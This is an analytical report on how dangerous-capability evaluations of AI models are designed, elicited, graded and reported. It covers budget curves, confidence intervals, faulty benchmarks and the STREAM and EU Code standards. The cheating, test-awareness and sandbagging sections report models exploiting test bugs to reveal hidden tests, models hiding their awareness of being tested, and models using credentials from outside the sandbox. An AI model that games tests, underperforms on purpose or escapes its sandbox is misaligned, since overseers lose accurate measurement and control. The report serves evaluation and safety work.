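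Some models stop early although they could do more. ExploitBench, a benchmark of models' ability to exploit known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, addresses this with two test conditions. In one, the model makes a single uninterrupted attempt of up to 300 turns. In the other, the software tells it to keep trying whenever it gives up before the limit without full success. Testers can compare the two scores to see how much of a low score comes from giving up.

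In expert red teaming, the specialists themselves elicit the model's capabilities. Those who tested Mythos 5.1 reported that it offered optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it, then readily revised the plans. Anthropic counts this among the weaknesses that keep the model below CB-2. But an attacker could write the challenge into the prompt, or have a second copy of the model criticise every plan.

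Anthropic calls getting the most scientific help from a model "challenging and error-prone", even for expert researchers who know language models well. Its own red teamers may therefore have missed some of what the model can do.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker can try again. If a model has a chance p of solving a task and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is

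1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts (an invented figure) and the attempts are independent, eight attempts give it a 57% chance of solving a task at least once. But attempts are often far from independent. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine would also average 10%, and extra attempts would not help it solve more. Testers can distinguish these cases by reporting how many different tasks the model solved at least once.

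The choice between the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. Someone who asks for a software exploit can run each one and keep the one that works, so the share solved at least once is the better guide. Someone with eight biological designs may have to test each in a laboratory, which takes time and money, so the average better reflects how much the model helps them.

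### Reading score against computing budget

The best way to check whether a budget was large enough is to plot the score against it. The horizontal axis shows the computing budget per attempt, usually with each step twice as large as the one before, and the vertical axis shows the score. If the curve is still rising at the last point, the testers have not reached the model's ceiling. These numbers are invented:

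| Tokens per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 18% | 30% |
| 500,000 | 29% | 37% |
| 1 million | 40% | 40% |
| 2 million | 51% | 41% |

A team that tested only at one million tokens would report that the models were equally capable. But Model A gains 11 points with each doubling, while Model B has almost stopped improving. If the danger line were 60%, one more doubling at the same rate would take Model A past it. Model B's score gives some reassurance, but only for the tools and prompts in the test. A better scaffold could produce a new, higher curve, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo.

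Real models have changed places in a similar way. Mowshowitz, a commentator who publishes as thezvi, reports in *Claude Opus 5* that on two cyber benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour budget but fell behind with six hours. On the RNA task, Anthropic found Opus 5 modestly better than Mythos 5 with the standard budget, but slightly worse on most measures in a longer version of the task. A developer that argues from comparison with an earlier model should therefore compare the two at a large budget, because a short test can hide an advantage that makes the new model more dangerous.

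Many models now have effort settings that control how long they think, and developers sometimes plot scores against those instead. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June system card, gives scores for a set of hard programming problems. Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort, 29.3% at a very high setting and 30.9% at the maximum, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% to 6% at every setting. Fable 5's curve seems to level off at the end, but a reader who does not know how many tokens each setting used cannot tell how much more thinking the model did at the maximum.

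The horizontal axis should also show the budget the model used, which may be less than the budget it had. Anthropic's internal test CoBench asks a model to diagnose engineering problems that the company's staff have solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for such work. Anthropic says one possible reason is that Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations with the same token budget.

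Testers can reasonably stop when another doubling adds less to the score than the random variation between attempts. If money or time runs out first, they should report the score as a lower bound and show the curve.

### Were the people on the RNA task given more?

The dispute over Anthropic's RNA task is about this kind of budget. The people in the comparison group had at most two to three hours, while each model attempt had two hours, one million tokens and a graphics processor for the calculations. Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and worried that the test understated the model's ability.

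The reviewers valued the model's tokens at $50 and people's time at $150 to $250 an hour. At those rates, two to three hours of a scientist's time costs $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. Their published range is lower than this, and they do not show how they got it from these prices.

The $50 is also the highest possible price for the tokens. According to IntuitionLabs, the 5.1 models cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so the tokens would cost $50 only if the model wrote all of them. If it read half and wrote half, they would cost $30 and the ratio would be 10 to 25. The cost of the graphics processor would narrow the gap slightly.

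The reviewers are right that the people had more resources, if the cost of one person's time is compared with the cost of a single model attempt. That is the fairer comparison because Anthropic's benchmark uses the average of the attempts, and no attempt could build on another. Other comparisons give smaller gaps. In hours, the two sides were nearly equal, and all eight of a model's attempts together cost up to $400, about the same as one person's time.

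Equal spending would make a fair contest between people and models, but it would not show the most the model can do. The CB-2 threat concerns well-resourced teams, and such a team is very unlikely to stop at $50. A fixed allowance of tokens also becomes cheaper over time. The price of a million output tokens has fallen to $40, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The people judging the risk need to know whether the score would rise with a larger budget.

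Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly, but the card contains part of an answer. In a second version of the task, each model had 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure than it had with the standard budget. So, as the reviewers suspected, its standard scores understated what it could do.

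This second version does not show how much the budget contributed, because Anthropic changed the time, the tokens and the information at once. Doubling the tokens is also a small increase for a test of this kind. Anthropic could measure the budget's effect by running the original task, without the reports, at one, two, four and eight million tokens. It could also publish how many attempts reached their limits. If most ended before reaching them, a larger budget alone would change little.

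The dispute has limited consequences for the CB-2 judgement, which did not rest on the RNA task. A similar dispute would be serious if a developer had used such a task to rule out a capability.

### Leaving room for later improvements

People keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, such as better scaffolds, further training and worked examples. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that a model with only some of the skills for a dangerous task might learn the rest from material in its prompt. Low scores on the separate skills are therefore less reassuring than they seem.

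A developer can allow for later gains with a margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 60% would be dangerous and that better prompts raised the score by 12 points during testing. If the developer expects a similar gain before it next assesses the model, it should not treat any score above 48% as ruling out the danger. The size of the future gain is a guess, but a developer that leaves out the margin is assuming there will be no gain.

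The margin also has to cover the testers' own mistakes. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic acknowledged problems in its safety processes, including oversights that it discovered late and that could have led it to underestimate the model. Anthropic tests extensively, so reviewers should expect similar mistakes elsewhere.

The right margin depends on what attackers can do with the model. Developers have advantages over ordinary users, such as helpful-only versions and the ability to train the model on dangerous tasks. These advantages disappear if an attacker steals the weights or the developer publishes them. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore train the model on the dangerous task before claiming a rule-out. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can use a smaller margin, as long as it repeats the test when better scaffolds appear.

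### When a model cheats

Cheating can make a score too high. METR defines it as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

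METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks and measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
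|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the lowest figure with Claude Opus 4.6's and describes 270 hours as nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

Each method assumes something about what the model would have done without the loophole. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. When METR left these attempts out, it had no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the middle estimate has a very wide interval.

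METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The time horizon was therefore not load-bearing, although it was the most visible number in the evaluation. A reviewer would have to check OpenAI's scores instead.

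The usual method is the riskiest of the three for a rule-out because it treats every cheating attempt as evidence of weakness. A tester could learn more by closing the loophole and running the affected tasks again. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. In a cybersecurity evaluation, a model that breaks into the test environment has demonstrated a relevant skill, even if it never did the task.

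### Test awareness and deliberate underperformance

A model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do worse than it could. Researchers call this sandbagging, and it makes the score misleading. Recognising the test does not in itself make the score wrong, just as exam results can be valid even though students know they are being examined.

Developers have measured a model's awareness of being tested mainly by counting how often it mentions that it may be in a test. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored lower on this measure than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the newer model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. A lower count can therefore mean that a model is less aware or only that it mentions its awareness less often.

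By November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model, reasoning about the test environment, and described its situational awareness as substantial.

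When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is harder to interpret, as are its poor scores. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and most of the tasks could not be solved inside it. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 may have done better partly because it behaves better when it suspects a test. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Opus 5.5 had a similar rate of 3.3% and voiced suspicion less often.

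Testers have several checks for sandbagging, all of them partial:

- They can read the model's reasoning for signs of a plan to do badly. This works best if the developer has never trained the model to make its reasoning look good, and METR commends OpenAI for refraining from such training. But Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.
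- They can examine the model's internal activity. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for awareness that the model did not voice, and also tried suppressing the internal signals associated with it.
- They can compare test results with everyday work. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, and a model that did well at work and badly in a similar test would arouse suspicion.
- They can train the model on the task, which may force it to show its ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* accepts that this might work for known kinds of cyberattack, but not for abilities beyond those of any human, because nobody could supply the training examples.

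Together, these checks provide some evidence that a current model is not sandbagging crudely and often. They cannot rule out rare or well-hidden cases, and a clean result is hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had detected and reported the incidents and would probably have noticed something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

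METR believes ordinary pre-release tests cannot resolve this, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. It has since published a proposal to analyse developers' internal incidents and check whether training suppresses evidence of worse problems.

How much the remaining doubt matters depends on the threat model. If the danger is a person misusing the model, testers only need to find the abilities that a person could bring out. An ability that the model hides from skilled testers will usually be out of an attacker's reach too, unless the attacker has better methods. But a model acting on its own aims could use abilities it never showed anyone, so a low score is much weaker reassurance about that threat, even when the testers have made all six choices well.

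## Sound test items, grading and sample sizes

Even if testers choose the right task and bring out the model's best performance, the score can be too uncertain to support a decision. A test is reliable if it would give nearly the same score with new questions of the same kind, new attempts or a different grader. How close the scores must be depends on the difference the test needs to detect, because a test that can distinguish 20% from 60% may not distinguish 55% from 60%.

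A reliable test can still be invalid. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes an imaginary coding benchmark with very stable scores, whose questions came from a popular tutorial website. The models that trained on that website score highest, so the benchmark measures memorization. Adding questions from the same source would make the scores more precise, but they would still measure memorization.

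### A score on 48 questions

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has decided that a true success rate below 60% would rule out a dangerous capability, and its model scores 55% on 48 questions. The standard error estimates how far such a score typically strays from the model's true rate by chance. For questions with right-or-wrong marks, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Here it comes to about 7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 41% to 69%, so the result does not rule the capability out. A model with a true rate of 62% would score 55% or less about one time in six.

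Only the upper end of the interval matters for a rule-out, so the developer can use a one-sided 95% bound, which lies 1.645 standard errors above the score. On 48 questions that bound is 67%. If the score stayed at 55%, about 270 questions would bring the bound below 60%. A team planning a test should aim for more, because a model with a true rate of 55% will score above 55% about half the time. An 80% chance of a successful rule-out would require roughly 600 questions.

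In the Anthropic paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this way of calculating intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that it fails on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate.

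In the example, the Wilson interval runs from 41% to 68%, so the choice of formula hardly matters. It matters when the success rate is near zero, where a developer would most like to claim a rule-out. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a set, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%, and a 16% success rate may be far too high for a task that an attacker needs to complete only once.

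### Related questions and repeated runs

The calculation so far assumes that each question gives independent information. But many tests include several questions about one scenario, and a model that misunderstands the scenario may get them all wrong. Miller found that adjusting for such groups made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and nearly twice as large on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages.

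Testers can also run the same questions many times, which reduces the uncertainty from the model's inconsistent answers but not from the choice of these 48 questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for comparing test results, warns that treating repeated answers as independent makes the standard error too small.

The table shows how both points affect the invented score of 55%. The correct calculation for ten runs assumes, as in Miller's example, that question difficulty is spread evenly.

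| Test design | Standard error | One-sided upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 48 unrelated questions, one run | 7.2 points | 67% |
| 12 scenarios of four questions that the model gets all right or all wrong | 14.4 points | 79% |
| 48 unrelated questions, ten runs, wrongly counted as 480 questions | 2.3 points | 59% |
| 48 unrelated questions, ten runs, counted correctly | 4.5 points | 62% |
| 270 unrelated questions, one run | 3.0 points | just under 60% |

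The mistake in the third row would lead the developer to announce a rule-out that its results don't support. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave the bound at about 62%, so the developer has to write more questions.

Repeated runs are enough only when a developer cares solely about a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes this from the model's accuracy on all similar questions. A risk judgement almost always needs the broader measure, with its wider interval, because an attacker will not ask those 48 questions. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the broader measure.

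### Comparing two models

Developers whose argument relies on a comparison with an earlier model need a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the noise cancels out. Under his illustrative assumptions, a test still needs about 970 questions to detect a difference of 3 points 80% of the time.

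On the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 54%. If each question counts as one right-or-wrong answer, each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Without the question-by-question results, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 6 points to a gain of 10. If those results were available and the models' answers had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would run from a fall of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. The scores therefore don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger than GPT-5.5. To claim that it is no stronger, a developer has to state the smallest gain that would matter and show that the interval excludes it.

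### How many people an uplift trial needs

The power of a trial is the chance that it will produce a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Power depends heavily on how often people succeed without the model. In the Active Site laboratory trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence. The table gives the approximate number of people needed in each group, starting from that rate and using a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level.

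| Success rate with the model | 80% power | 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 13.2% (double) | 320 | 525 |
| 19.8% (triple) | 100 | 165 |
| 33% (five times) | 30 | 55 |

Hong and colleagues' trial had fewer than 80 people per group. They planned for 90% power, assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. But at the 6.6% rate they observed, they calculate that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Tripling the odds would raise the success rate to about 17.5%, and a trial of this size would miss that increase more than a quarter of the time.

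Most uplift studies are much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study with 15 red-team cells, a laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight people and a pilot with five people per group. With five people per group, even four successes with the model against one without it is not a statistically significant difference.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how strictly such studies should follow power calculations. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that power calculations matter less in a descriptive study, which aims to learn how people use the model and where they get stuck. It suggests a group of about 1/p people, where p is the chance that an attacker would give up on the AI after a failed attempt. If p were 5% (an invented figure), the group would need about 20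 people. That may be enough to discover common ways of failing, but a developer could not use such a small study to claim that uplift is low.

Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, so that they rarely miss a dangerous model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) instead sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims to limit false alarms, which would raise the sample size in the table from 320 people to about 540. That rule is sensible for a researcher claiming that AI helps people. But a developer who used it to test whether a model is dangerous would miss more real effects unless they also recruited more people.

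A small enough trial will nearly always find "no significant difference", so that result is not evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers name the largest harmless effect in advance and check whether the data exclude anything larger. In the Active Site trial, the 95% interval for the model group's rate of finishing the core sequence ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, which excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling.

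### Questions that reject correct answers

A faulty question pushes the score in the same direction every time, so neither more runs nor a larger set of questions with the same faults will correct the error. Suppose 30% of a test's tasks reject correct answers. A flawless model would score about 70%, so no model could reach an alarm threshold of 75%, however dangerous it was.

The same fault could reverse the conclusion of the 48-question example. If the model got 26 questions right, and every correct answer is marked wrong on 14 of the other 22, then it succeeded on 26 of the 34 sound questions, or 76%, which is far above the 60% line. The fault distorts the comparison less if the developer set the line using the scores of people who answered the same questions under the same marking, because it would have lowered their scores too.

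Faults on this scale are common even in prominent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects, and three experts checked each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly because the tests required details that the task description left out. In one problem, the tests require a function name that the description doesn't give, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

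The audit covered only problems that models found hard, so its fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems are sound, about 16% of the benchmark is faulty. A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, close to the best score at the time, 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports that an outside audit of the whole set found between 15% and 24% of tasks unsolvable.

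Yet the best score on those tasks had reached 80.3%, which would be impossible if every broken task rejected every answer. Some faults raise the score. The engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Models may also guess an unstated requirement or find the answer elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many faults lower the score and how many raise it, as well as the total.

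Even mathematics questions with a single correct answer can contain errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

These three benchmarks measure general skills, and many outsiders have examined them. Private tests of dangerous capabilities get far less scrutiny. Their fault rates may be lower, since some developers write them carefully for a single purpose, but readers cannot check. A developer that relies on such a test should have people who did not write it review the questions. For a rule-out, the reviewers should start with the questions the model failed, because a fault there would hide an ability. For a rule-in, they should start with the ones it passed.

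To help find suspicious questions, NIST suggests estimating each question's difficulty from the results of many models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, these estimates correlated only weakly with the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. A question that strong models fail and weak models pass is worth checking.

### Grading written answers

Open-ended answers add another source of error because someone has to judge whether they are good enough. A useful rubric lists what a correct answer must contain and which mistakes would make an answer useless. If a rubric gives equal credit for every step, a short answer that would work can lose marks, as seems to have happened to Mythos 5 on one virology task.

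Two graders should mark a sample of the same answers separately. Raw agreement can look better than it is, because graders who pass most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each pass 70% of answers and agree on 80% of them. They would agree on 58% by chance alone, so kappa is only 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The developer should then find out where the graders differ and rewrite the rubric, because averaging their marks would hide the disagreement.

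Many developers use a language model to grade answers because it is quick and cheap. They need to compare its marks with those of experts, and overall agreement is again a poor guide. Suppose an automated grader rejects 15% of good answers and accepts 5% of bad ones. If 60% of a model's answers are good, the grader will agree with the experts 89% of the time and still report a score of 53%. Testers who know both error rates can correct the score:

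true rate = (reported score − share of bad answers accepted) / (1 − share of good answers rejected − share of bad answers accepted)

With this grader, the 55% in the 48-question example becomes 62.5%, which is above the line. The grader's error rates are also estimated from a sample, which adds uncertainty. They have to come from the tested model's answers, because a grader that graded an older model accurately may misjudge a newer one that writes differently. Changing the grader between releases would make the scores hard to compare.

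Experts are also an imperfect standard. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers were more likely than the AI agents to call a task broken, and their judgements overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. The engineers formed an opinion from the task itself before they saw the agents' analysis. Anyone who checks an automated grader should likewise form an opinion before seeing its mark, because they may otherwise go along with it.

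Blinding means that graders don't know who or what produced the work. In the Active Site trial, two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples, and staff mixed samples from both groups before testing them. Blinding is harder for written plans because graders may recognise a model's style, but testers can put all the plans into a common format. Red teamers usually know which model they are probing and may expect the newest one to be the most capable. A developer could give them the new model and its predecessor unlabelled and see whether their grades differ.

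### Leaked questions

A model that has seen a test's questions and answers in training can score well from memory. OpenAI looked for this in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given little more than the problem's ID. In a separate check, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on knowledge of a later software release.

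Leaked questions usually raise scores, so they are less of a problem for a rule-out than faulty questions. A low score despite a leak is, if anything, more reassuring. Leaks do more damage when a developer uses a high score as proof of danger, or compares two models when only one was trained on the questions. If the earlier model had memorised answers and the new one had not, the new model could be much more capable and still score no higher.

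Developers can search training data for test questions and remove them. Test writers can help by password-protecting their files and adding a canary string, which is unique text that makes copies easy to find. Keeping the questions private from the start is safer. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, in which NIST tests models on data that their developers cannot see.

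Keeping test items secret makes their faults harder to find. Outsiders found some of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro only by reading its tasks. For tests of dangerous capabilities, where the questions themselves may be hazardous, the best compromise is to let a few independent reviewers see everything. A reader should also ask who already has access. For example, Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

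### Why the line has to come first

A developer that sees a score before deciding what counts as dangerous can always set the threshold just above that score. This can happen without dishonesty, because people who have worked on a model for months will find good reasons to think a worrying result came from a flawed test and will look less hard for flaws in a reassuring one.

Other choices besides the line can change a result, so the developer should also write down which model version and questions it will use, how many attempts it will count, how it will treat refusals and cheating, and whether the score or the upper bound has to fall below the line. The treatment of cheating alone greatly changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

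Running many tests creates a similar problem. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one. *evalci* applies standard corrections that require stronger evidence for each comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks, and ask researchers to report results with and without them. Reporting both is better for safety decisions, because the developer can follow up a false alarm with another test. Publishing only the reassuring results is a more serious problem, and no correction can fix it unless readers know about the other tests.

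Registering the plan with an outside party lets others check that it was written before the trial. Public registration can reveal sensitive methods, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes run a secure register and have independent experts review each plan before the trial begins. The plan doesn't need to contain much. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a hypothetical developer registered how it would interpret a troubleshooting score.

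Sometimes a threshold turns out to be wrong. After the Active Site trial ended, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that participants had to produce to a fifth of the original figure, because the materials supplied had made the first target unrealistic. They did this before they knew which participants had used models, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour one group. A developer testing a single model cannot blind itself in this way. If it has to change a threshold after seeing the score, it should publish both thresholds and the conclusion each supports.

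## Published minimum requirements and how far reports meet them

Several published documents describe what a developer should do, or at least report, before basing a risk judgement on an evaluation. The most detailed are STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. STREAM covers what a developer tells the public, while the Code covers how the developer tests a model and what it tells the regulator. Neither sets a pass mark, so a reviewer still has to judge whether a test is good enough for the conclusion it supports.

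### STREAM's 28 criteria

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025, after taking comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks and has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns partial credit for meeting a criterion's minimum, and most criteria also list further details that it needs for full credit. The table gives one example from each group.

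| Group and number of criteria | Example of a minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | Name the ability tested and the threat model, including the type of attacker | Explain why the test suits that ability, and note any major limitation |
| Test construction and grading (9) | Describe how the answer key or grading rules came about | Describe any quality checks on them |
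| Elicitation (3) | List the prompting, tools and scaffolding | Describe them in detail, with the limits on time or tokens |
| Model performance (3) | Give a measure of uncertainty with the score | State the number of runs |
| Baseline (5) | State how many people took the test and their qualifications | Explain how the developer recruited them |
| Interpretation (5) | State what evidence could have changed the conclusion | State whether the developer registered this in advance |

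No evaluation has to meet all 28 criteria. Three of the grading criteria apply only to human graders and three only to automated ones, and neither set applies to a multiple-choice test. Some of the baseline criteria apply only when there is no human baseline. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline therefore must meet 15 criteria of its own, plus the five on interpretation, which a developer can meet once for the whole report.

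One criterion that is especially useful for finding load-bearing evaluations requires the developer to state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability. If an evaluation is not core to the safety assessment, the report must say so explicitly, which is enough for full credit. For any other evaluation, full credit requires the report to give the score ranges that would indicate the capability is present or absent, explain why it uses those ranges, and state whether the developer set them before running the evaluation.

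A developer could easily get credit by calling every test non-core. But another criterion requires it to explain how far each evaluation contributed to its conclusion, so it would have to reveal that the conclusion rested on something else. Readers should still do the reversal check themselves, because a developer might label a screening test as background information even though it stopped testing because of a low score on that test.

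The interpretation group also requires the developer to predict how much the model could improve with better tools and prompting over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if it is publishing the weights. The developer must also report how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they had any notable disagreements about them.

### Good reporting of a bad test

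A reviewer gives a report 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partially satisfies, and nothing for the rest. Only information in the report counts, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline published by a benchmark's designers unless the developer repeats it in the report. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion.

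A total score can hide the most important omission. A report that satisfied 19 of 20 applicable criteria would score at least 95%, even if it never stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Reviewers of a load-bearing evaluation should therefore check each criterion separately and ignore the total.

McCaslin and colleagues agree with the common objection that good reporting is not good testing, and warn that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations and risk judgements are highly flawed. One of their model answers illustrates the problem. In it, an imaginary developer tells two government institutes in advance that it will raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the AI model raises novices' success rate by 30 percentage points or more. The others concern benchmark scores, attempts to bypass the safeguards, internal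 tests and an expert panel's opinion.

Under this rule, a model that raised novices' success from 5% to 35% would keep its lower rating unless two other conditions also held, even though such a result is the strongest evidence on the list. The rule is poor, but readers can see this only because the developer published it, which is a good argument for reporting standards.

STREAM's scope is a more serious limit, because McCaslin and colleagues do not consider version 1 sufficient for red teaming or uplift trials, and Anthropic's CB-2 judgements rested mainly on those. An appendix offers preliminary advice on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that developers disclose how they designed the task, why they chose their measurements and whether they consulted specialists. Many interviewees strongly doubted that a written plan could stand in for a real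 threat. This criticism applies to the scenario trials in Anthropic's system cards, which required such plans.

McCaslin and colleagues expected to revise the standard, and thought it would be fairly easy to extend it to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

### What the EU Code requires

The systemic-risk duties in the EU's AI Act are binding, and the European Commission would begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In a statement reproduced on the same site, people who drafted the code's safety chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties.

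The Code describes one way to comply with the Act, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, so any of them with a model covered by these duties would have to show compliance in another way. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

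A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. Appendix 3 requires the evaluations in that assessment to have internal validity (flaws in the test do not explain the result), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the attackers in the risk scenario, and must give the model at least the tools it is likely to have in normal use. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores.

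Under the Code, methods should generally be "at least state-of-the-art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer with a clearly weak model could therefore rely on an easy test that the model fails instead of running an expensive trial.

Testers also need enough time. The Code gives at least 20 working days as an example of a suitable period for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. SecureBio had at most 15 working days between receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra and the due date of its final report, and only six with the updated versions. Testers who reuse an existing test may need less time, but a developer that gives external testers three weeks should explain why that is enough.

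Samwald and colleagues also set conditions for the thresholds. For each of the main risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. GPT-6.2 Astra has already reached the higher of OpenAI's two levels in cybersecurity, so OpenAI would need to add a tier to meet this condition. Anthropic gives no figure for the expert judgements that decide whether a model has reached CB-2, so a regulator could reasonably ask how it measures this.

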